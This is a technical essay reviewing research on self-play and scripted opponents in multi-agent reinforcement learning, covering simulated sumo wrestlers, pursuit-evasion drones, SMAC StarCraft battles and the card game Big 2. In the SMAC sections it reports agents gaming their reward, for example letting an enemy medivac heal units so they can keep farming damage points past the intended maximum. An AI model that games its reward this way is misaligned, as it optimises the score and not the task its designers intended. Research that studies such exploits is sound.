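In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to compete in four games. The bodies were either humanoids with 17 motorised joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. In Run to Goal, two agents race to opposite ends of a field. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner. In Sumo, each wrestler tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

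A win normally pays 1,000 points and a loss −1,000, but some outcomes don't sum to zero:

| Outcome | One side | Other side | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Draw in Run to Goal or Sumo | −1,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 |
| Blocker stops the runner but ends up on the ground | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Goalkeeper touches the ball, saves it and stays standing | 2,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

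Bansal and colleagues added the goalkeeper's extra points because they made its defending look more realistic. The rule for draws changes the game more. In Sumo, a wrestler scores 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for either a defeat or a draw. If a draw scored 0, a losing wrestler would have a reason to stall. But the rule also gives the wrestlers a common interest, since both would score better if they took turns winning than if they kept drawing. About a fifth of the Sumo games in their comparison of training schemes were draws.

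Untrained agents almost never win by accident, so Bansal and colleagues began with shaped rewards and faded them out. At step t an agent receives

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)Rₜ,

where sₜ is the shaped reward and Rₜ is the result of the game, paid only at the last step. The weight α falls steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. This usually takes up 10–15% of training.

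Some of the shaped terms are mirrored. For instance, the runner loses points for its distance from the goal, and the blocker gains them. The Sumo terms are not mirrored, and a humanoid wrestler gets 5 points for every step it spends upright and loses points for effort, impacts and distance from the centre of the ring. Standing for 200 steps earns as much as a win. When Bansal and colleagues left the shaped reward on throughout training, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre, and they lost clearly to wrestlers whose shaped reward was gradually phased out.

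### When one side pulls ahead

At first, Bansal and colleagues trained each agent against the latest version of its opponent. In Run to Goal with ants, one agent got ahead early in training and the other never caught up.

This is hard to reverse because an agent that loses every game receives −1,000 whatever it does. Its critic soon predicts −1,000, so every action has an advantage of zero and the policy gradient is zero too. Under the rule for draws, the agent doesn't learn from holding out until time runs out either. Training against older, weaker versions of the opponent helps because the losing agent sometimes beats them, so its reward again depends on what it does.

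Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from past versions, which made training more stable. To find out how far back to draw them from, they trained four agents for each body in Sumo and had them play each other at many points in training. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
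|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of training | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All of training | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Humanoids and ants both won the fewest games when they trained against only the latest version of their opponent. Humanoids did best when opponents were drawn from the latest half of the training history, and ants did best when opponents were drawn from all of it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over, so games against it don't help with training. Some of the differences may be due to chance because there was only one agent per setting.

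A much newer study of boxing robots also found that training against older opponents helped. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoids with 29 joints and later tested the trained boxers on real robots. A boxer loses when any part of its body other than its feet touches the ground. Boxers trained against uniformly drawn past opponents beat boxers trained against the latest one in 62.35% of about 82,000 bouts. The full RoboStriker method also trains a second network to imitate the boxer's own past behaviour, as in fictitious self-play, and its boxers beat those trained against uniformly drawn opponents in 68.52% of bouts.

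Yin and colleagues define the game as strictly zero-sum, but in training a fifth of the reward's weight goes to moving like recorded human boxers. Each robot earns this part separately, so the reward is only partly mirrored. In the full method, the robots first practise against an opponent that stands still. Without this practice, only 5% of their punches landed with any force, compared with 68.5% for the full method.

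Self-play can sometimes be unstable even with a pool of past opponents, as Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They taught half-metre-tall robots to play one-against-one football. The robots first learned to get up and to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost at once. They then played full games against earlier versions of themselves, drawn uniformly at random. The resulting policy still worked on real robots.

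### Overfitting to a training partner

Two agents that keep pace with each other can still learn too narrowly. When Bansal and colleagues trained a pair for a very long time, each agent became good at beating its partner but did poorly against opponents from other training runs, even when only the random seed differed. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a summary of the same work, describes the policies as "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents". To fix this, they trained three policies at once and drew each one's opponents from current and past versions of all three. Humanoid wrestlers trained this way did significantly better against wrestlers trained alone. Ants did about equally well either way, possibly because ants from different runs fought in similar ways.

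*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced PSRO and a way to measure this overfitting. Researchers train the same pair of roles several times, then match players from different runs. If players who trained together earn D on average and players from different runs earn O, the loss from overfitting is (D − O)/D. In a small laser tag game, players who had learned independently lost 34.2% of their reward when matched with players from other runs. A pool-based method related to PSRO reduced this loss to 5.5%.

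This formula would not work in a strictly zero-sum game. The two sides' rewards would average zero whether policies played their partners or strangers, because one side's loss is always the other's gain. In such a game, researchers have to measure, for each role separately, how a policy's results change when only its opponent changes. This test is called cross-play, and it is the most informative one in the drone studies below.

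An agent that overfits to its opponent can still learn skills that work in other settings. Bansal and colleagues exposed a humanoid trained in Sumo to simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and compared it with a humanoid trained only to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker lasted 179. In the strongest, the wrestler lasted 123 and the walker 95.

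Training against a pool of old versions doesn't make an agent hard to exploit either. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) examines the agents that Bansal and colleagues released, which had trained against randomly chosen old opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. It shows that these agents are vulnerable to adversarial policies, which are opponents trained specifically to make one fixed agent lose.

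### Rewards for a drone with a net

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one drone to catch another in a net. The pursuer and the evader are equally agile, and an episode lasts at most ten seconds, or 1,000 steps. Both policies learn at the same time with PPO, each against the latest version of the other. Their rewards at each step are

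pursuer: catch − distance − contact − own crash − own commands

evader: −catch + distance − contact − own crash − own commands − wall.

| Term | Size | Who gains or pays | Mirrored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 10 | Pursuer gains, evader pays | Yes |
| Distance from net to evader | 0.001 per metre, each step | Evader gains, pursuer pays | Yes |
| Contact between the drones' bodies | 0.1 each step | Both pay | No |
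| Crashing or leaving the arena | 30 | Only the drone that does it pays | No |
| Commands for fast rotation | 0.0002 times their size | Each pays for its own | No |
| Flying close to a wall | Grows exponentially near the wall | Only the evader pays | No |

The catch and distance terms cancel when the two rewards are added, leaving only penalties. The small distance term is there because the reward for a catch comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a catch three seconds away adds only about half a point to the pursuer's current return.

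Neither drone is rewarded when the other crashes, because Gavin and colleagues wanted the drones to learn pursuit and evasion, not how to make each other crash. As with the boundary penalty in hide-and-seek, a mirrored version would have given more points for driving the opponent out (30) than for catching it (10).

The large crash penalty also made it necessary to penalise the evader for flying near walls. Suppose an attack catches the evader with probability p and ends in a crash for the pursuer with probability c. If the pursuer otherwise gets nothing, attacking has a positive expected reward only if 10p is greater than 30c, so a catch must be more than three times as likely as a crash. This condition often fails near a wall. Evaders quickly learned to fly close to the walls, where pursuers avoided following them, so Gavin and colleagues penalised the evader, but not the pursuer, for entering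 a buffer zone along each wall. In an arena measuring 40 by 40 by 14 metres, this kept the evader to a central space of 20 by 20 by 4 metres.

A drone can benefit from its opponent's crash even when it gets no reward for it. A crash ends the episode, so an evader that is about to be caught avoids losing 10 points if the pursuer hits a wall first. When both drones used learned policies in the large arena, the evader escaped in 31.9% of episodes, and the pursuer crashed in more than half of those. In a smaller arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres, the evader escaped in 16.5% of episodes, and the pursuer crashed in 86% of those.

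Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) removed most of this leftover incentive in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*. They too give neither drone a reward when the other leaves the arena, but they end the episode there and credit the learner with its critic's estimate of what it would have received if play had continued. An evader in a hopeless position therefore still gets a low return when the pursuer flies out.

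The pursuer's and evader's rewards, like those used by Gavin and colleagues, are not symmetrical. The evader receives a bonus for every step it survives, and the pursuer receives a reward for getting closer, but neither amount is subtracted from the opponent's reward. The capture reward is mirrored only at moderate speeds. If the pursuer closes in too fast, it receives less than the evader loses, which discourages head-on collisions.

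### A pursuer that misses a hovering target

During training, the pursuer and evader drones studied by Gavin and colleagues repeatedly overtook each other in performance. The pursuer learned to fly and made its first catches while the evader, held back by its wall penalty, was still slow and predictable. Then the evader learned to dodge, and the pursuer's return collapsed. The pursuer found a new way to catch the evader, and the pattern repeated several times. The drone that fell behind always caught up, unlike the ants in Run to Goal.

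Both reward curves eventually levelled off, which Gavin and colleagues take as a sign that the drones were approaching a Nash equilibrium. They then tested the drones against hand-written opponents, running 10,000 episodes for each pairing. One scripted pursuer uses pure pursuit, flying straight at the evader, and another uses proportional navigation, a guidance rule adapted from missiles. One scripted evader hovers, and the other steers away from the pursuer and the walls. The table gives the percentage of episodes in the large arena that ended in a catch.

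| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Scripted moving evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned pursuer | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The learned pursuer was the best of the three at catching the evader it had trained with, but it usually failed to catch a stationary target. It rarely crashed in these episodes, and 74% of them ran out of time.

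These results contradict the suggestion of an equilibrium, because the evader could reduce the pursuer's catch rate from 66.5% to 20.7% by hovering. The evader's other penalties don't reverse this. Counting 10 points for each catch and 30 for each crash, before discounting, the evader loses about 7.1 points per episode with its learned policy and about 3.2 by hovering. The flat curves show only that the two policies had stopped improving against each other. PPO makes small changes to a policy that flies fast, and nothing in the results suggests that such changes would have taught the evader to hover.

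Gavin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is overfitting, since the evader was always trying to escape during training and the pursuer probably never met a stationary target. The second is that the pursuer has no memory and cannot tell that the target will stay where it is. Lack of memory cannot be the main problem, because pure pursuit has no memory either and caught the hovering evader every time. The pursuer also observes its own velocity and the evader's relative velocity, which is enough to work out that the evader is currently still.

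Results from the smaller arena support the overfitting explanation. Gavin and colleagues trained a separate pair of drones there, and this pursuer caught the hovering evader in 90.7% of episodes. They suggest that the tighter space made evaders slow down more often, so the pursuer had some practice against nearly stationary targets. Once crashes are counted, neither scripted evader did better than the learned one in this arena, so this pair passes the test that the large-arena pair fails. But testing two scripted evaders is far from searching for the best response.

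### Uniform and prioritised pools

A pool of past opponents might have prevented this. Gavin and colleagues suggest that more varied opponents could help, and two studies from later in 2026 compare ways of choosing opponents.

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the pursuer a slightly different task, which is to get close to the evader and keep it inside a cone-shaped field of view. The mirrored core of the reward depends on the distance between the drones, which is set to the maximum whenever the evader is out of view. Each drone also gets its own penalties for excessive speed, jerky commands, and flying too close to a wall or the other drone.

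When the agents trained only against the latest opponent, results swung back and forth early on. Later, in every run, the pursuer kept the evader in view more than 90% of the time, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse of the evader's strategy. The high figure could also mean that the game simply favours the pursuer. But the pursuer from 30,000 steps of this training kept an evader following simple scripted rules in view only 42% of the time, so the learned evader was far from a best response.

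Tang and colleagues then trained both drones in successive rounds against pools of frozen opponents, drawn either uniformly or by priority. The next table shows how the final policies performed against scripted opponents. Low figures are good for the evader, and high figures are good for the pursuer.

| Training opponents | Learned evader in view of scripted pursuer | Scripted evader in view of learned pursuer |
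|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 50% | 42% |
| Uniform pool | 5% | 81% |
| Prioritised pool | 30% | 88% |

When both drones followed scripts, the evader was in view 16% of the time. Training with the uniform pool made both drones much better than the scripted ones. The prioritised pool produced a slightly better pursuer but a much worse evader. From the third to the sixth round, it was in view 34–58% of the time, compared with 3–5% for evaders from the uniform pool.

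*AgilePE* gives a more favourable account. Tang and colleagues interpret the rise to 81% as better survival by the evader, but a higher figure means the evader spent more time in view. The column makes sense only if it records learned pursuers chasing a scripted evader. The paper also describes the prioritised agents as slightly more vulnerable to simple scripts, which understates a sixfold difference in the final evaders' figures.

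It is also unclear which opponents the prioritised pool favoured. Tang and colleagues' description of the method has each drone concentrating on opponents it already defeats well, but their description of the experiment has it meeting opponents in proportion to how often it fails against them. These rules are opposites, and only the second matches the usual prioritised sampling used for AlphaStar. Either could have produced a poor evader, because practising against easy pursuers teaches it little, while practising mainly against strong learned ones may let it forget how to deal with a simple chase.

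### Three pursuers against one evader

Gavin and Bronz (2026) specify how they choose training opponents in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their drones train against the latest opponent in half of the episodes and against a pool of past opponents, weighted towards the hardest, in the other half. The task is also different, with three pursuers chasing a single evader.

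When the pursuers catch the evader, each pursuer gains 10 points and the evader loses 10. As in hide-and-seek, the reward is mirrored between any two opponents but does not sum to zero over all the agents. The evader also gains 0.04 points for every step it survives, and each pursuer loses the same amount. Only the pursuers are now penalized for distance. If two pursuers collide, they lose 10 points and the episode ends, because pursuers had learned to spread out more slowly under milder penalties. Crashes still carry a 30-point penalty, and the other side gains nothing from them.

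Gavin and Bronz score each episode from the pursuers' side to decide which opponents are hard. The score is 1 if the evader crashes, 0 if the evader escapes or a pursuer crashes, and 1 − t/τ if the pursuers catch the evader after t of the τ steps allowed. The evader's score is 1 minus the pursuers'. Opponents are then weighted by AlphaStar's formula, (1 − x)ᵖ, with p = 2 and x as the learner's average score instead of its win rate. If the pursuers always catch one evader after two seconds out of ten and another after nine, their scores are 0.8 and 0.1, and they meet the second evader about 20 times as often. The two sides' scores are exactly mirrored, even for crashes, although the rewards for crashes are not.

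Gavin and Bronz compared this scheme with training against only the latest opponent. The table shows some of their cross-play results as the percentage of 10,000 episodes that ended in a catch. The scripted pursuers combine proportional navigation with rules for avoiding collisions.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest only | Evader trained with prioritised pool |
|---|---|---|---|
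| Scripted | 71.9% | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained against latest only | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Trained with prioritised pool | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

How often pursuers catch the evader they trained with is a misleading measure of the evader's skill here. Pursuers trained only against the latest opponent caught their own evader in 50.9% of episodes, while those trained with the prioritised pool caught theirs in 88.4%. Yet in cross-play, the evader from the prioritised pool was the hardest to catch for every other team of pursuers that Gavin and Bronz tested, and none of those teams caught it in more than 22.5% of episodes. Its own pursuers caught it so often because they were much better than the other teams.

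The pair trained against the latest opponents is not an equilibrium for either side. Its evader could have more than halved the catch rate by flying like the evader from the prioritised pool. Its pursuers would have done better to follow the script, which caught the evader they trained with in 64.7% of episodes. The pair from the prioritised pool is an equilibrium among the policies compared. None of the other pursuers did better against its evader. The pool's pursuers caught one other evader, which controlled its velocity instead of its thrust and rotation, in only 76.9% of episodes, but that was because it crashed in about 15%, so it did worse under the reward function. An equilibrium within a small table of policies is only weak evidence of one in the full game, as *Adversarial Policies* found with the wrestlers.

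The comparison also cannot separate the effect of prioritising hard opponents from the effect of using a pool, because Gavin and Bronz did not test a pool sampled uniformly. They suggest that three pursuers leave the evader fewer ways to escape, which probably reduces overfitting even when training against the latest opponent.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues did compare both kinds of pool with training against the latest opponent, using three training runs for each method. Their prioritised version favours hard opponents less strongly than Gavin and Bronz's does. It spreads 70% of the sampling weight equally across all opponents and gives only 30% to the hardest. If a pool has ten opponents and the learner loses to just one, that opponent appears in 37% of episodes and each of the others in 7%. The pool also keeps its original hand-written controllers throughout training, so the learned drones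 keep facing opponents that behave simply, which addresses the weakness behind the missed hovering target.

Both pools gave higher average success across the two roles than training against the latest opponent. The advantage remained when the drones started from different positions and after retraining in a larger arena. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues then tested the controllers on two real quadrotors of about 40 grams each, in 42 flights against both learned and hand-written opponents. In the real flight by Gavin and colleagues, a physical pursuer caught a simulated evader seven times in 28 seconds.

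## Predator-prey, StarCraft battles and Big 2: scripted opponents in place of learned ones

The pursuer drone trained only against a learned evader usually failed to catch a hovering target. Many researchers instead write the opponent by hand and train only one side. This makes learning easier and scores easier to compare, but the learner may do well only against the script.

### What a script changes

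Suppose a scripted opponent picks action b in state s with a fixed probability π(b | s). If the learner picks action a, the probability of moving to state s′ is

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The learner's reward averages over b in the same way. The opponent is now part of the environment, so the problem is an ordinary single-agent one or, for a team of learners with one shared reward, a purely cooperative one. The designer no longer has to choose a reward for the opponent, so the question of whether the rewards sum to zero does not arise.

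If a script covers the left target 60% of the time in the attacker-defender game, striking left earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average and striking right earns 0.6. The attacker should therefore always strike left, however long it trains. Its score rises towards 1.2 as it learns, whereas in self-play the average reward can stay flat while both sides improve. The attacker can exceed the game's value of 3/4 only because the script plays badly. A defender that learned would cover left every time and reduce this attacker's score to 0, so the best response to the script is as exploitable as any policy in this game can be.

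The formula assumes that the script's action depends only on the current state. If the action also depends on the script's last target, or if the designer picks one of several scripts before each game, the learner can't see part of the situation and has to infer it from the opponent's behavior.

### Simple tag and the hard-coded prey

Lowe and colleagues introduced a predator-prey task called simple tag in 2017. Three slow predators chase one faster prey on a plane with two obstacles. In the published code, every predator receives 10 points when any of them touches the prey, and the prey loses 10. These rewards sum to 3 × 10 − 10 = 20, so they are not zero-sum, but the reward for a catch is still mirrored between the prey and each predator, as in hide-and-seek. The prey also loses points for straying too far from the centre, without the predators gaining any, so the reward is only partly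 mirrored.

A designer could make the catch reward sum to zero by tripling the prey's penalty for being caught to 30 points. If there were no boundary penalty, the prey's best responses would stay the same, because its whole reward would be multiplied by three. With the boundary penalty, the change would make the penalty for leaving the area a third as large relative to the penalty for being caught.

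Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, removed the prey's reward altogether and replaced its policy with a fixed rule. At every time step, the prey does the following:

1. It samples a set of candidate positions.
2. For each position, it measures the distance to the closest predator.
3. It moves to the position where this distance is largest.

Suppose one candidate position is 2, 5 and 6 units from the three predators, and another is 3, 3 and 4 units from them. The first is further away on average, but the prey picks the second because the closest predator would be 3 units away instead of 2. The rule doesn't depend on where the predators are heading, so they could learn to drive the prey towards a waiting teammate.

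Peng and colleagues scripted the prey because they wanted "a purely cooperative environment". They were studying teamwork, in particular how a critic should judge the joint action of many agents. The predators receive a shared reward of 10 points for touching the prey and nothing otherwise. Peng and colleagues also limited the agents' view so that the predators could see one another only about 60% of the time.

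When every team of predators chases the same scripted prey, a higher score means a better team. Peng and colleagues used a shared prey to compare their method with MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues had introduced together with simple tag. In games with six and nine predators, those trained with the new method learned to chase the prey, while those trained with MADDPG mostly chased one another. If each team had trained with its own learned prey, the scores would have been much harder to interpret, as they were for Gavin and Bronz's drones.

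The fixed prey also made it easy to build a harder test of teamwork. In one variant, the team gains 10 points when a predator touches the prey with a teammate close by, but loses 1 point when the predator is alone. If a teammate is nearby with probability p, the average reward for touching the prey is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 1/11. Whether an action is good therefore depends on what the other predators are doing. Peng and colleagues' standard critic cannot represent this, because it is built so that whatever raises one agent's own estimate also raises the team's. Neither the standard version of their method nor MADDPG learned anything useful here, but a version without that constraint learned to catch the prey.

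Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a learned prey in a small tag experiment. To compare two training methods, they had to match the predators from each method with the prey from the other. Predators and prey trained with the paper's own method both did better in these matches, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

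### SMAC: an enemy with a single order

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, a team of agents that share one reward fights a short battle against a scripted army. Each agent controls a single unit and sees only its surroundings, whereas AlphaStar ran a whole economy and army. SMAC became perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative learning.

The SMAC paper described the enemy as StarCraft II's built-in AI at its "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the enemy's behaviour looked so simple. They ran three of the battles with agents that acted at random, keeping the random seed fixed and changing only the AI's difficulty level. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and the agents' rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. They then removed the AI player from the game altogether,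 which made no difference either.

They concluded that the built-in AI never gives the enemy soldiers any orders. Instead, a short script in each map file orders them to "attack-move" towards a certain point, usually where the agents start. The soldiers march there, attack whatever they meet on the way and then guard the point. They choose their targets automatically but get no orders to retreat, regroup or change the plan.

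*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how learners exploited this. If the agents hide at the start, some enemy soldiers reach their destination, find nobody to attack and get stuck there. The agents can then kill them one at a time. Many trained teams won this way in a battle of three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots. (Stalkers shoot from a distance, and zealots fight hand to hand.) Researchers counted this battle among the hardest in SMAC.

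A fixed enemy can also let flaws in the reward do more harm. SMAC rewards the team for each point of health it removes from the enemy, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and scales the total to a maximum of 20. Michalski and colleagues rebuilt SMAC as a lighter program, SMAClite, in which healing an enemy soldier does not reduce the agents' reward. In one battle the enemy has a medivac, an aircraft that heals soldiers. The trained agents left it until last and stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that it could heal them, which gave the agents more health to shoot away. Their average reward reached 24.63, above the intended maximum of 20. A learned enemy with the opposite reward would have lost points with every round of healing and shooting, which would have given it a reason to stop.

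In large battles, the reward also gives little weight to winning. When the agents' 27 marines fight 30 enemy marines with 45 health points each, the agents can earn 1,350 points for damage, 300 for kills and 200 for the win. After the total is scaled to 20, the win is worth only about 2.2 points. *JaxMARL* (2023) reports that agents acting at random get about 10 points in this battle. It introduced another replacement for SMAC, called SMAX, in which damage and victory each always count for half the reward.

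### Winning without looking

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, beat the scripted enemy in an even simpler way, by training agents that could see only the time step and their own identity number. Without information about friends or enemies, such an agent can do little more than repeat a memorised sequence of actions.

The experiments used two standard methods for teams. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO, and QMIX estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines these into one value for the team. In several battles, including one with three stalkers and five zealots on each side, the agents trained blind with MAPPO did as well as agents that could see. At least one of the two methods produced a good blind policy in all but four battles.

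Blind policies can work because the soldiers in SMAC always start in the same places and the enemy always follows the same order. If nothing in a game is random, the same actions always lead to the same result, and some fixed sequence of actions is as good as any policy. This holds even when the enemy's script reacts to the agents, because it reacts to the same actions in the same way every time. Memorising moves would not be enough to beat an unpredictable opponent.

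Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomizes the soldiers' types and starting positions before each battle. It also gives each type of soldier its true range of sight and attack, apart from a minimum attack range. With these changes, blind agents failed in every battle. Agents with normal sight won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal, but very few when 20 of them faced 23 enemies.

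These changes vary the situations but not the enemy's behaviour. According to Deng and colleagues, SMACv2 still takes the opponent's strategy from the map file. Agents trained on SMACv2 have to observe the battlefield, but they can still specialise against an enemy that follows one simple plan.

### Mixing the scripts

Deng and colleagues tested QMIX and MAPPO against an enemy with more than one plan. For a battle of 10 marines against 11, they wrote two enemy scripts, one that attacks the nearest agent and one that attacks the weakest. Both algorithms learned to win nearly every game against either script alone within two million steps. When the enemy picked one of the two scripts at random, QMIX won 36.88% of games and MAPPO won 39.38%.

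The two scripts call for opposite responses from a wounded marine. It should fall back if the enemy attacks the nearest agent, but step forward if the enemy attacks the weakest, to draw fire while the others shoot. The agents lose time because they first have to work out which enemy they face. These results come from a fairly short training run, so they do not show how well a team could do against the mixture with more training.

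Deng and colleagues built a benchmark, SMAC-HARD, around this idea. A system of language models wrote and refined its enemy scripts, and the environment picks one at random for each battle. They trained some teams against these mixed scripts and others against SMAC's default enemy, all for ten million steps. The table shows how often each group beat the mixed scripts.

| Battle | QMIX, trained on mixed scripts | QMIX, trained on default enemy | MAPPO, trained on mixed scripts | MAPPO, trained on default enemy |
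|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 99% | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 8 marines on each side | 96% | 4% | 64% | 5% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 68% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 99% | 34% | 99% | 41% |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 79% | 75% | 99% | 45% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 34% | 53% | 94% | 54% |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Teams trained against the default enemy did badly in almost every battle. In 12 of the 23 battles, none of the four methods that Deng and colleagues tested this way won a game. The scripts may not be the only cause, because Deng and colleagues also rebuilt the environment so that a second player could control the enemy. Every team trained in the original environment lost every game even against a single defensive building, which has few strategies to choose from.

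The last row shows how much can depend on one targeting rule in a script. In SMAC, the zealot switches to whichever marine is shooting at it, so two marines can win by taking turns shooting. In SMAC-HARD, it keeps chasing the same marine, which has to run without a mistake while the other shoots, and no method learned to do this.

Stalkers facing zealots kept more of their skill. They can win by kiting, which means shooting, retreating out of reach and shooting again. Deng and colleagues argue that three stalkers can beat three zealots by simply attacking, but must learn to kite to beat five, and that kiting also works against other scripts. If so, agents learn more transferable skills from harder battles, even when the enemy's script stays the same. MAPPO's results fit this explanation, with its win rate rising from 41% to 54% as the number of zealots increased. But QMIX did best against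 four, and a fourth method, HAPPO, won 37% of games against three zealots and none against four or five. Against five zealots, QMIX even did better after training on the default enemy than after training on the mixed scripts, so varied opponents don't guarantee a better policy within a fixed training budget.

Other researchers have since tested agents against the mixed scripts, for example in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). SMAC-HARD also gives the enemy the same observations, actions and rewards as the agents, so researchers can replace the scripts with a learned opponent. Deng and colleagues offer this as a starting point for self-play research, but their main experiments use only scripts.

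### Adjustable scripts in SMAX

SMAX also supports self-play, which according to *JaxMARL* would take a lot of engineering in SMAC. Its built-in enemy follows a better script than SMAC's, which consists of a single order. According to *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026), each enemy soldier makes its own decisions, pursues the opponents it can see and tends to keep the same target between steps.

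Kim and colleagues turned this script into a family of opponents. They varied whether the enemy shoots, whether it attacks the closest, the weakest or a random agent, and whether it sticks to its target. Two more settings, with three options each, control how it moves and which agents it goes after. An enemy that shoots has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 versions. One that doesn't shoot has 9, because only the last two settings affect it. With three starting distances between the armies, these 63 scripts make 189 configurations.

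Kim and colleagues trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 of these configurations and tested them on those and on a few new ones. The win rates below are averaged over five battles, with eight training runs for each.

| Training method | 3 configurations: seen, unseen | 10 configurations: seen, unseen | 30 configurations: seen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 64%, 62% | 58%, 17% | 52%, 23% |
| MAPPO | 76%, 67% | 54%, 20% | 54%, 17% |
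| MAPPO with an imagined adversary | 42%, 35% | 32%, 2% | 47%, 10% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 95%, 89% | 76%, 55% | 64%, 34% |

Training on more scripts did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar enemies. MAPPO's fall from 67% to 17% does not prove that variety does harm, because the columns use different test configurations. All the teams also trained for ten million steps in total, which is about 3.3 million steps per configuration with 3 configurations but only about 0.33 million with 30.

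The method in the third row applies an idea from robust control. The designer trains the team against an imagined adversary that disturbs the team's actions in the most harmful way, instead of varying the real enemy. This is also a zero-sum game, but it made the teams worse against both familiar and unfamiliar scripts. Apparently, training for the worst disturbance of its own actions does not prepare a team well for an enemy that chooses its targets differently.

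Kim and colleagues also gave MAPPO a network that predicts the enemy's configuration from the course of the battle. Across all three sizes of training set, this raised the win rate against unseen enemies only from 34.5% to 40.1%. Deng and colleagues stress the problem of identifying the enemy in their explanation, but this result suggests that it is only part of the difficulty.

Kim and colleagues' own method reached 59.5%. It adds a shaped reward for actions that affect what the enemy does next. A network learns to predict the enemy's response, such as how it will move if an agent changes position, and agents earn extra reward for changing what most influences that response. A scripted enemy helps here because its way of responding stays fixed throughout each battle. Against an opponent that learned, the predictions would keep going out of date, but their study does not cover this case.

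### Big 2: one script, old copies or the current policy

In the StarCraft battles, a team that trained against one script at least learned to beat that script. An experiment with the card game Big 2 suggests that agents can fail to learn even this. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents to play the game, in which four players each try to be the first to get rid of their 13 cards. Each player sees only its own hand and the cards already played.

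In Big 2, the winner scores the number of cards left in the other three hands, and each loser scores minus the number left in its own. If the losers hold 3, 5 and 8 cards, the scores are 16, −3, −5 and −8, which add up to zero. But with four players, two can both gain at the expense of the others, so their interests are not strictly opposed and the minimax theorem does not apply.

Patwa compared three sources of training opponents: the current policy, earlier checkpoints from the same run, and a script called Smart. Smart scores each legal play on factors such as how many cards it sheds and whether it leaves low single cards behind. Each agent trained for 320,000 games, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. It then played 1,000 games each against Smart, a random player, and a "greedy" script that always plays its weakest legal combination. Three copies of the opponent filled the other seats,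 so an agent of equal strength would win 25% of games.

| Learning method and training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, past checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, past checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
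| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Monte Carlo Q estimates the value of each action from the final scores of games in which the agent chose it. With both methods, agents that trained only against Smart did worse against Smart than agents that trained against the current policy and had never played Smart.

This is surprising because an agent with enough training and a large enough network would learn a best response to Smart. The agents maximise their average score, so no other policy could average a higher score against Smart. Patwa's explanation is that a deterministic opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, so the agent sees less of the game and tries fewer kinds of play. This particularly handicaps Monte Carlo Q, which learns only about actions it has taken. In self-play, the opponents start weak and improve with the agent, so they keep exposing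 its current mistakes. Old checkpoints offer more variety, but the agent may spend many games beating opponents it has already overtaken.

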